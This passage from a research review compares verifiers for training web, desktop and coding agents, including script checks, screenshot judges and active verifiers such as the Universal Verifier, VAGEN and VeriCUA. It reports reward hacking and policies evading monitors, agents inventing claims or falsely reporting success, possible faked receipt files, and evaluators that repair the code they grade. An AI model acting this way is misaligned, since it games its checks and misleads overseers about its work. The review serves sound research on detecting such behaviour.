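More capable judges remained more effective during training. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking, while large ones increased the incentive to evade the monitor. Replacing hard problems with easier ones reduced the share of unmonitored runs that hacked from 100% to 60%, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited judges only on hard problems.

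These results don't refute the Qwen team's, because Wong and colleagues kept each monitor fixed during a run, while the Qwen team kept adding patterns to its list. The Qwen monitor also covers an agent's commands and network access, which are probably harder to disguise than the text of an answer. But no method in Wong and colleagues' experiments fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

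The Qwen team's runs partly fill the gap that Gupta and Joshi see in training studies of agents. But they lack two things the survey recommends reporting: a trusted measure of success separate from the training reward, and results for more than one family of models. Testbeds designed for the purpose could supply the trusted measure. Rajan lists CATCH (September 2026), a testbed for reward hacking in coding, among the environments where hacking is known by construction, so researchers don't need a second monitor to detect it.

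## Judging recordings of web and desktop tasks

An agent that edits a spreadsheet or orders a product usually leaves a changed file or a new database row rather than a program to test. Developers who control the computer or the website can write a script that reads the file or database after the attempt. Developers usually can't do this on a live site, so the verifier has to rely on a recording of the screen and the agent's actions.

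### Scripts that read the application's state

*OSWorld* (2024) presents a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications. Each task includes instructions for setting up the computer and a script that checks the result, whatever steps the agent took. WebArena applies the same approach to websites. It uses six self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a software development platform, so a script can check what the agent changed.

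Each evaluation script fits only one task, and *AgentStore* (2024) describes OSWorld's scripts as hand-crafted. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to find a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site and make an offer in a comment. A script for this task has to identify the listing and recognise an offer, and neither rule would help check whether an agent had changed a delivery address. The script may also reject an agent that found a different but equally valid listing.

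Benchmarks that use live websites also need maintenance. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe one that checks whether the agent reached particular web addresses or page elements, which can fail when the site changes. They re-examined 650 tasks from an older benchmark, Mind2Web, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that rewards based on objective evidence, such as page addresses or form contents, are complete or impossible to game.

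For *AgentRewardBench*, six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and several model judges. The table shows results for the rules and for the judge with the highest overall precision, which used GPT-4o and was given a text description of the final page.

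| Verifier | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (estimate) | J (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 14% | 0.70 |

The last two columns assume that 27% of attempts succeeded, since Rosset and colleagues count 356 labelled successes among the 1,302.

Lù and colleagues rank verifiers by precision, because a developer who fine-tunes a model on accepted attempts wants few failures among them. The rules have higher precision than the judge, but they reject 44% of successful attempts. The judge has the higher J, which determines how strongly GRPO separates successes from failures on average. This advantage could disappear during training if the policy learned to produce failed attempts that the judge accepts.

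The rules' precision also varied, from 100% on WorkArena (a set of tasks in business software) to 79% on WebArena and 25% on AssistantBench, where agents answer questions using live websites.

The expert labels contain errors too. When two experts labelled the same WebArena attempts, they agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts had called successful and considered eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the agent had to open an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

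### What a judge of recordings sees

A passive judge needs no new script for each task. *WebVoyager* (2024) relied mainly on human graders but also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. The researchers gave the model the task, the agent's responses and the last few screenshots, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. According to Rosset and colleagues, GPT-4V's verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.3% of 300 tasks.

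The judge's settings have changed since then. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses the last 15 screenshots and replaces GPT-4V, which OpenAI had deprecated, with GPT-4o. Its comparison with older agents therefore reflects differences between the judges as well as the agents.

Xue and colleagues found that agents' final answers often contained invented claims, which can mislead a judge. Their own judge, WebJudge, doesn't see the final answer. It works in three steps:

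1. A model lists the key requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those above a threshold.
3. A model reads the task, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, then decides whether the agent succeeded.

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, selects screenshots separately for each criterion. The three judges receive different evidence:

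| Evidence | WebVoyager's evaluator | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | none | key requirements | weighted rubric |
| Screenshots | the last ones, up to a limit | those most relevant to the task | those most relevant to each criterion |
| Agent's actions | no | yes | yes |
| Agent's final answer | yes | no | yes |

Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always improve its verdicts. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini judge with different views of the final page. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot, 61.5% with a text description, 62.1% with both and 60.7% with neither. In the last case the judge had only the history of the attempt, so the small drop in precision suggests that it relied heavily on the agent's own account, which a policy can easily learn to change.

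A lenient judge can also make agents look better than they are. To investigate why developers were reporting success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager's tasks, Xue and colleagues tested six agents on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. Human graders found that the best agent completed 61% of the tasks. The judge accounted for only part of the difference, because WebVoyager's tasks are also easier. A simple program that ran a Google search and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

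### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt, and the model tended to write criteria the agent had already met. Rosset and colleagues separated the two steps to prevent this.

They also had to stop the model from adding requirements. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also asked for ticket information and links to the event and the songs, which the user hadn't requested. One attempt scored 5 out of 9 on that rubric, which counted as a failure. Without the extra criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and counted as a success.

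Criteria can also depend on each other. In another task, the agent had to find which member of two bands had the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for the wrong choice but none on the next criterion, because the agent looked up the net worth of the person it chose. The attempt still fails on outcome because the answer is wrong.

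The verifier then rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few with the highest ratings for each. It breaks ties in favor of the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state. It extracts evidence from the chosen screenshots and scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal an invented claim. For example, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page the agent had opened showed 2.8%.

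The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that apply. One user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights on particular dates, or a note if there were none. The agent got 2 out of 2 for running the search, 7 out of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed, and 1 out of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the 0.8 that the team counts as success. If there had been no such flights, the seat-price criterion would not have counted toward the score.

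Another pass looks for side effects that the rubric doesn't cover. It caught an agent that put a coolant sensor in the shopping cart when the user had asked it only to compare delivery options. Such checks are hard to get right. In Lù and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4o mini judge was right in only 6% to 7% of the attempts where it reported side effects.

Finally, the verifier sets the outcome reward by deciding whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. For a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the whole procedure takes 65 model calls, many of which can run in parallel.

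### Error rates and base rates

Rosset and colleagues tested the three judges on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their own experts labelled the internal set of 140 attempts. Raters hired through Browserbase labelled the external set of 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table gives the outcome error rates and the J calculated from them.

| Set | Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
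|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Internal | WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Internal | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |
| External | WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| External | WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
| External | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

The difference between the judges matters more when success is rare. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and ten succeed. At the internal rates, WebJudge accepts on average 6.7 of the successes and 19.8 of the 90 failures, so only 25% of the attempts it accepts are successes. The Universal Verifier accepts 6.8 successes and 0.9 failures, so 88% of the attempts it accepts are successes. Nearly all of this difference comes from false positives, since the two judges accept almost the same number of successes.

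At the external rates, the Universal Verifier accepts 6.9 successes and 7.2 failures, so just under half of its acceptances are correct. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 8% lowers J by only 0.07 but has a large effect on a policy that rarely succeeds.

### How strong is the evidence?

The internal rates probably make the Universal Verifier look more accurate than it is, because one of its developers used this set to improve it over 32 experiments. The set is also small. The published rates are consistent with it containing 59 failed attempts, and a verifier that makes no mistakes on 59 failures could still have a false positive rate of about 5% on a larger set.

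The tuning didn't use the external set, but that set's labels weren't independent of the verifier. The raters first judged each attempt without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, then read its verdict and reasons and could change their judgements. The error rates above use the second set of judgements. Measured against the first set, the Universal Verifier rejected 62% of successes and accepted 5% of failures, which gives a J of only 0.33.

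The raters changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. The published rates imply that the number of successes fell from about 30 to 17, so the verifier's false negative rate halved without any change in its verdicts.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier helped people find mistakes they had missed. Some examples support this, including one in which an agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 set the right filters but chose a car that wasn't the cheapest in the results. But a detailed explanation can also persuade people who are unsure, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Showing some raters an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict would help distinguish them.

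The labelling also affects the claim that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first round, κ was 0.57 between two raters but 0.39 between the verifier and the raters. The verifier reached the human level only after the raters had read its reasons.

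The human raters gave the same outcome verdict on about 80% of attempts and agreed less often about process. A verifier's measured error rate therefore depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct.

WebJudge's accuracy also differs between studies. With o4-mini, it agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts in the evaluation by its developers, Xue and colleagues, but on only 64% in Rosset and colleagues' external set, though both used Online-Mind2Web tasks. A net change of 13 labels out of 106 could explain about 12 points of the gap. Much of the rest may be due to the agents, since the external set used Fara-7B and Xue and colleagues tested six others. A judge's accuracy on one agent's attempts may therefore not predict its accuracy on another's.

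### A better model or a better procedure

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its procedure, not to GPT-5.2. They put GPT-5.2 in the older judges and also tried weaker models in their own. These are the values of J on the internal set:

| Model | WebVoyager's evaluator | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | not tested | 0.52 |
| o4-mini | not tested | 0.45 | 0.60 |
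| GPT-5.2 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest J with every model, so the procedure helps. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge became stricter but no better overall. Its false positive rate fell from 22% to 7%, while its false negative rate rose from 33% to 57%.

The Universal Verifier's near-zero false positive rate depends on a strong model as well as the procedure. With GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of failures. On the external set, switching WebVoyager's evaluator to GPT-5.2 raised its J from 0.28 to 0.54, closing most of the gap with the Universal Verifier's 0.61.

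All of these versions produce some false negatives. If a policy succeeds in only one of eight attempts, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the success gets no credit, which slows learning most on hard tasks. The policy may also learn to avoid the details that lead to rejection, which would be useful if the user cares about those details.

The error rates may differ for stronger agents. The Universal Verifier accepted 71% of GPT-5's attempts at WebVoyager tasks, while the benchmark's own judge accepted 90.6%. If the Universal Verifier rejected 32% of successes and accepted almost no failures, it could accept at most about 68% of attempts, even if every attempt succeeded. So it probably rejected fewer successes here, accepted more failures, or both.

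All of these tests used finished agents, so they don't show whether a policy trained against the Universal Verifier would find attempts that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Training on imperfect judges

In *WEBLICA*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent using a passive judge to provide the reward. They built the training environment from recordings of real websites and from thousands of websites written by a coding model. The judge, GPT-4o, received every screenshot and action, along with criteria for the task, and labelled each attempt as correct, incorrect or blocked by a website failure. They discarded the blocked attempts.

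The agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, first learned from recorded attempts that the same kind of judge had accepted. It then went through reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on three benchmarks that use live websites.

| Benchmark | Before all training | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6 | 39.2 |
| DeepShop | 24.1 | 34.2 |
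| WebTailBench | 21.8 | 33.5 |

The judge agreed with people on 88% of attempts, but Kar and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were false positives, so readers can infer little about J from the agreement rate alone. If 12 of 100 attempts succeed, a judge that rejects everything also agrees with people 88% of the time, but its J is zero.

The improvement is too consistent to suggest that the judge was that bad. It also appeared in models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and performance on Online-Mind2Web rose during the paper's sample run. But model judges also graded the live benchmarks, so the policy might have learned behaviour that misleads judges in general. For WebTailBench, the team used WebVoyager's judge, which is given the agent's final answer and marked many failures as successes in Rosset and colleagues' tests. The gain on Online-Mind2Web is somewhat better evidence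 of real improvement, since that benchmark's judge isn't given the final answer.

The experiment shows that an imperfect judge can be good enough to improve a web agent. No run used an exact reward, so we can't tell how much the judge's errors limited the improvement. Many of the synthetic websites could allow that comparison, because they store values such as the contents of a shopping cart in the browser, where a script could read them.

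A more careful judge would also take a lot of computation. Each of Kar and colleagues' training steps produces 1,024 attempts of up to 25 rounds. If each attempt had 25 screenshots and the other numbers matched Rosset and colleagues' typical case, the Universal Verifier would need 43 calls per attempt, or about 44,000 per training step.

*WEBSERV* (2025) describes WebRL, another system for training web agents, which creates new tasks from earlier attempts as the policy learns, so that training can continue beyond a fixed list. A passive model supplies WebRL's rewards. A judge that worked on the original tasks may be less accurate on the new ones, and a rising reward can't reveal this. Success with such a system would show that the training method works as a whole, but not that the judge stayed accurate.

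*ZeroGUI* (2025) uses vision-language models, which read both images and text, to invent tasks and judge the agents' attempts. The agents trained first on the invented tasks and then on the test tasks themselves, with a model's verdicts as the reward in both stages. The paper reports relative improvements of 63% for one agent and 14% for another. The agents could adapt to the test tasks during training, so these improvements don't isolate the effect of the judge's accuracy.

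ZeroGUI's judge combines several verdicts on the same attempt. *VERICUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge's usual rule as a majority of four. A stricter rule would require all four verdicts to be positive. Suppose each verdict is positive for 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and errors are independent. Requiring unanimity would lower these rates to about 66% and 0.2%. J would fall slightly, from 0.70 to 0.65, but if one attempt in ten succeeded, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes would rise from 33% to 98%.

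Four verdicts from the same model on the same screenshots aren't independent. If something in the recording misleads the model once, it is likely to do so again. Voting therefore helps little against systematic errors, and the same is true of Kwok and colleagues' averaging of ratings.

Wang, Lu and colleagues retested ZeroGUI's judge using Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small open model. The judge agreed with the benchmarks' scripts on 71.5% of 414 desktop attempts in OSWorld, but on only 51% of 100 attempts at a hard subset of WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena. They then trained an agent on OSWorld with this judge as the reward. The share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9% to 45.4%, a gain of four tasks out of 280.

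This retest used a different agent and a small judge, so it doesn't refute ZeroGUI's own results. But it measured success with scripts instead of another model, and by that standard the imperfect judge barely helped. Some errors also occurred because the recording left out the evidence that decided the outcome, regardless of the model's ability. Wang, Lu and colleagues examined 33 such cases from OSWorld. In one, the agent had to turn off a presentation program's Presenter Console, but no screenshot showed the setting, so a verifier could check it only by opening the program's options.

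## Verifiers that run the program or inspect the application

The recording of the Presenter Console task didn't show the setting, so Wang, Lu and colleagues let their verifier use the presentation program after the agent had finished. The verifier prompted a second model to check the setting and named the menu that contains it. The second model found the setting in two steps. When a different verifier described the setting but not its location, the same model searched for nine steps without finding it.

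An active verifier can obtain evidence that a recording leaves out. A screenshot doesn't show whether the agent saved an edited document or what a button does. The last screen of a purchase may look the same whether or not the shop accepted the order.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, give the example of an agent asked to buy a book called *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has to open a shopping app, search for the book, place the order and pay, while the verifier only has to open the order page and look for the book.

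As evidence that checking is easier than doing, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, but correctly judged 83.1% of its attempts. Checking also took fewer steps, an average of 17.4 compared with 28.5 for doing the tasks. However, a verifier that accepted every attempt would be right 55.9% of the time, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

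The example also depends on the shop having an order page, which shows the result in one place. Most programs have no equivalent, which may be why the Qwen team finds checking code harder than writing it. If the user bought the same book last month, the order page may already list it, so the verifier must compare the page with what it showed before the agent started.

### From the last screenshot to the live application

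Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN (February 2026), starts with cheap evidence and operates the application only when it needs to. A language model first condenses the agent's record into a list of what appeared on the screen and what the agent did. The list leaves out the agent's plans, which may rest on mistakes. VAGEN then works through up to three stages:

1. It reads the list and looks at the final screenshot.
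2. It retrieves earlier screenshots that seem relevant.
3. It inspects the live computer by running shell commands or Python code, or by using the mouse and keyboard.

VAGEN stops as soon as it has enough evidence. On phones it can't run commands or code, so it uses only the screen.

The table compares VAGEN with the best passive judge in the study and with ProRe, an earlier active verifier that relies mainly on inspecting the application. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 361 attempts by the same model. The error rates and J are estimates calculated from the published precision and recall.

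| Verifier | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive judge | 84.7% | 24% | 10.5% | 0.66 |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 19% | 9.2% | 0.72 |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 11% | 4.8% | 0.84 |

These figures use human-corrected labels. Two researchers reviewed the attempts that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failures and agreed that 34 of them were successes, about 14% of all successes. In one, the agent had changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands, but the script accepted only a change made through the interface. Measured against the scripts' original verdicts, VAGEN's accuracy is 83.1% and the passive judge's is 78.1%, so the gain shrinks from 8.2 points to 5.0.

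Most of this gain seems to come from inspecting the live computer. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's inspection tools, its agreement with the scripts fell to 78.5%, close to the passive judge's. Agreement fell to 79.4% when they removed only the mouse and keyboard, and to 82.0% when they removed only the commands and code.

VAGEN used an average of 11.9 screenshots and 1,218 output tokens per attempt. ZeroGUI's passive judge used more screenshots (14.1) but fewer tokens (832), and ProRe used about twice as many screenshots as VAGEN. These counts exclude the resources needed to keep the live computer available until the verifier has finished.

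### Two verifiers called VeriCUA

Two groups published verifiers named VeriCUA in October 2026. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained a small model to decide what to inspect, while Sun, Yu and colleagues (*VeriCUA*, 2026) gave an existing model a procedure to follow.

| | Wang, Lu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the checks | trained model with 1 to 4 billion parameters | Gemini 3 Flash, without further training |
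| Inspects by | clicking and scrolling | reading files, databases and the current screen |
| Live platforms tested | OSWorld, MobileWorld, WebArena-Verified | AndroidWorld, OSWorld, ScienceBoard |
| If the evidence is unclear | gives no reward | abstains |
| Used to train an agent | yes | no |

Wang, Lu and colleagues' verifier consists of a judge and a probe. The judge reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, writes three to five criteria, and marks each as met, violated or unresolved. It sends the unresolved ones to the probe, a separate model that operates the application and returns what it finds. The judge can use the probe at most twice, for up to 15 steps each time.

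A well-chosen check can save many steps. If a task requires notes on every slide, a single slide without notes proves that the agent failed. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it had the probe compare every slide, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes.

The judge first learned from about 1,270 examples by another model, Kimi-K2.6, that had ended in correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it as follows:

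| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose that using the probe always led to the correct verdict, for a reward of 0.7. A judge that is right with probability q from the recording alone earns 1.7q − 0.7 on average, which is more than 0.7 if q is above about 0.82. These rewards therefore train the judge to skip the probe when q is above that threshold, even though it will make some mistakes.

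Wang, Lu and colleagues couldn't train the judge with GRPO because it would need several verifications of the same end state. Replaying the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, and each inspection may change it, so they compared the judge's rewards across different end states. This obstacle is smaller on some platforms. For example, Sun and colleagues restore a saved copy of a simulated Android phone in about 15 seconds.

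The table shows how often Wang, Lu and colleagues' judge and several others agreed with the benchmarks' scripts, in per cent. All the judges except GPT-5.4 used the same 4-billion-parameter model. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained theirs only on OSWorld tasks.

| Verifier | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI's passive judge | 71.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| VAGEN | 65.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
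| Untrained judge with probe | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with probe and examples | 81.4 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| Trained judge with probe | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 |

With this small model, VAGEN agreed with the scripts less often than the passive judge did on two of the three platforms. Access to the application evidently isn't enough if the model uses it badly. The trained judge used it well, and its agreement on OSWorld was 82.0% with the probe, compared with 74.1% without it.

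On average, the trained judge agreed with the scripts 5.4 points more often than GPT-5.4 did, but the two were almost equal on OSWorld. The trained judge's probe also used 48% to 60% fewer tokens. The trained judge disagreed with the scripts on more than a third of the web attempts, though some of these disagreements may come from errors in the scripts. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept only attempts that received the same script verdict in six replays, which removes unstable verdicts but not consistently wrong ones.

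Sun and colleagues' verifier first finds where an application keeps its data. On a phone, it looks at the installed apps, directories and database structure. It then writes a rubric and chooses checks for each requirement. If the task was to save a note, for example, the verifier has already found the directory to search.

Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. One reading of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but refuting it takes two separate checks. The verifier accepts the attempt if every mandatory requirement is confirmed, rejects it if any is refuted, and otherwise abstains.

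On AndroidWorld, the verifier can also compare the phone's storage with a record made before the attempt, which would solve the problem of the old book order. In one task, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three clips. The verifier found the extra clips in the phone's media store, while two other verifiers accepted the attempt.

The next table compares it with a script that the same model wrote for each task without first exploring the application. Abstentions count as rejections, and J is calculated from the published rates.

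| Platform | Script: false positives | Script: J | VeriCUA: false positives | VeriCUA: J | VeriCUA: attempts decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 16.9% | 0.68 | 7.7% | 0.80 | 82% |
| OSWorld | 25.9% | 0.52 | 13.9% | 0.57 | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 21.7% | 0.51 | 5.4% | 0.55 | 70% |

The false positive rates fell by 46% to 75%, but J rose only slightly on OSWorld and ScienceBoard because the verifier also missed more successes there. This tradeoff can still be worthwhile for a policy that rarely succeeds, since most of its attempts are failures that the verifier could wrongly accept. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 false positives on OSWorld to mistakes in the benchmark's scripts.

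Reading stored data mattered more for Sun and colleagues' verifier than for VAGEN, probably because VAGEN can click through an application to find a setting, whereas their verifier can only look at the current screen. Without stored data, their verifier decided only 45% of the AndroidWorld attempts.

In one set of tests, each verification took about 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script. At that rate, verifying the 1,024 attempts in one of Kar and colleagues' training steps would take about 40 million tokens.

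### What the policies gained

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small computer-use agent, with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the reward and to 30.5% with ProRe. The passive judges produced smaller improvements. Scripts measured success, so the agent couldn't have raised its score merely by learning to mislead VAGEN.

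Wang, Lu and colleagues found a smaller effect. With their trained verifier as the reward, the share of 280 OSWorld tasks that an agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, a gain of nine tasks. With ZeroGUI's passive judge, the gain was four tasks.

The verifier also rarely tried to use the probe in this experiment, doing so in only 4.28% of its decisions. Its verdicts agreed with the scripts 81.4% of the time. Given its false negative rate of 4.6%, it must have accepted attempts that the scripts rejected in at least 13% of its decisions. Some of these attempts may have been real successes, but in the rest the verifier rewarded the policy for failing.

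Differences this small are hard to interpret without repeated training runs. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter agent five times to click a job site's "Remote" filter when it needed to. The five versions did so on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens. They estimate that, with this much variation, a single-run comparison would get the direction of a typical published improvement wrong about a third of the time.

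### Pressing the buttons on a web page

A coding agent's web page can look right and have plausible code even though its menu doesn't open. To test such pages, *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that works in three steps:

1. A model reads the criteria and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records screenshots, changes to the page and error messages.
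3. A second model scores the recording and the source code against the criteria.

The Qwen team used a fixed list of actions instead of letting an agent choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, because choosing step by step would cost more and early mistakes could affect later steps. However, a fixed list can't adapt if the page reacts unexpectedly.

The team had first built a static judge that scored source code and screenshots against a rubric. Across eight models and 671 tasks, its ranking of the models was close to the human ranking (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between individual pages. Ties may explain part of the disagreement. Averaging over hundreds of pages can produce a good ranking of models even when many individual verdicts are wrong, but GRPO trains on the individual verdicts.

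The team then trained models with two static judges and with the interactive judge. Under the static judges, the policy learned to raise its reward by writing ever longer styling and script code. Under the interactive judge, the code length stayed stable and the policy scored higher on test tasks. The team attributes the difference to the interactive judge rewarding what the page does. This can't fully explain the difference, because the interactive judge also reads the source code, but extra code is less effective at hiding a feature that fails in the browser.

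The team also used the interactive judge to filter training data, without reinforcement learning. A Qwen-Plus model produced four pages for each task, the judge selected among them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selected pages. The team reports that the model's score on an internal benchmark graded by people rose from 78 before fine-tuning to 84 after it. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge's choices and how much from the additional training.

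### Reviewing a whole repository

The Qwen team also built an evaluator for agents that write a complete code repository from a description. A test suite written in advance can't cover every way of organising such a project, so the evaluator turns the description into a checklist, examines the repository, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score.

The team measured the evaluator's accuracy on 104 tasks, each with up to four candidate repositories. The original project's tests determined which candidate was best. Selection accuracy is how often the evaluator gave that candidate its highest score. Average loss is how far, on average, the chosen candidate's test score (from 0 to 1) fell below the best candidate's.

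The evaluator at first often read the code without running it and passed plausible programs that didn't work. The team revised its instructions five times:

| Version | Problem addressed | Selection accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judged code without running it | 57.9% | 0.086 |
| 2 | Tested functions but not the whole program | 63.9% | 0.088 |
| 3 | Repaired the code, reused its tests or excused its failures | 62.4% | 0.081 |
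| 4 | Read too much of the code | 67.4% | 0.089 |
| 5 | Needed stricter rules, in the team's view | 59.6% | 0.098 |

The second version addressed repositories in which each function worked separately but the program couldn't start, for example because of a missing import. The third addressed evaluators that fixed bugs before grading and so graded their own work. The fifth added more procedures and long lists of forbidden commands. The team kept the fourth version because it concluded that the model couldn't handle so many rules.

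The evaluator's accuracy at selecting the best repository rose by almost ten points between the first and fourth versions. The overall average loss didn't fall, because the average loss per wrong choice rose from 0.20 to about 0.27.

Some of the differences between versions may also be due to chance. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same model reached only 62.6% with the fourth version's instructions. The drop in the fifth version is similarly uncertain, because another measure comparing the evaluator's whole ranking with the tests' ranking barely changed (0.473 to 0.471).

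The team used the evaluator to select examples for fine-tuning a smaller model that had scored 11.4 on a repository-writing test. With about 9,100 selected examples, the model reached 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples raised the score to 24.8 but took more computation, so the evaluator helped most when the amount of training was limited. To serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, the evaluator would also have to rank ordinary attempts correctly, not just recognise good ones.

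### Looking without changing anything

An inspection can change the result the verifier is judging. Opening a message may mark it as read, and a click may accidentally save a document the agent left unsaved. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' system, each inspection starts from the state the previous one left.

The three verifiers for computer use guard against this differently. Wang, Lu and colleagues instruct the probe not to change anything. VAGEN has a read-only mode, which relies on similar instructions and a second model that checks proposed actions. Sun and colleagues enforce the restriction in software, which limits their verifier to a fixed list of reading operations and compares the relevant stored data before and after the inspection. This is the safest of the three, but the verifier can't press a button to find out what the button does.

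Developers can run a disposable copy of a web page or a repository, which makes it easier to test than an online shop operated by someone else. The verifier can read the shop's order page safely, but by then the agent has already bought the book. With 16 attempts per task, as in Cui and colleagues' training, one task could produce 16 real orders. Developers therefore need a simulated shop for training, where a script might be able to read the order directly from the database. An active verifier is still useful in a simulation if there are too many different tasks to write a script for each.

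Developers could check actions that can't be undone before the agent takes them. Sahu and Pandey propose a gate that allows such an action only if a second model approves it. But the second model sees only the same screenshot as the agent, so the gate is a passive judge. The second model also has to approve or reject the action before the order page or any other evidence of the result exists.

### Evidence that the agent left behind

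An active verifier can still rely on evidence that the agent produced. The Qwen team's evaluator sometimes ran the repository's own tests, which the agent had written. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can easily write a test with the same misunderstanding.

Sun and colleagues address part of this problem by separating observations from claims. The verifier can use a file or database entry to confirm a requirement, but it can use the agent's message that it has finished only as a hint about where to look. With these rules, the verifier rejected about 80% of the cases in which the agent had falsely reported success.

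However, the agent may also have written the file. Reading a file called "receipt" shows that the file exists and what it contains, but not that anybody paid. This doesn't matter for a task such as writing a note, where the file is the result. For a purchase, the verifier needs a record that the agent can't edit, such as the shop's own list of orders. If the verifier accepts a receipt file as proof, a policy trained for long enough might learn to create convincing fakes.

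### Active but frozen

Access to the application gives a verifier more evidence, but a policy can still exploit the verifier's remaining errors. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept their verifier frozen while they trained the agent. At first the verifier's verdicts matched the scripts 4.2 points more often than the untrained version's did, but over the later half of the run the lead fell to 3.2 points. This one-point drop is too small to show that the policy had begun to exploit the verifier, though a longer run might make this clearer.

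As future work, the Qwen team recommends updating its repository evaluator as the policy improves, because an evaluator tuned on weak repositories may not be able to tell good ones apart. So far, it has described such updates during training only for its behaviour monitor, which adds newly discovered shortcuts to a list.

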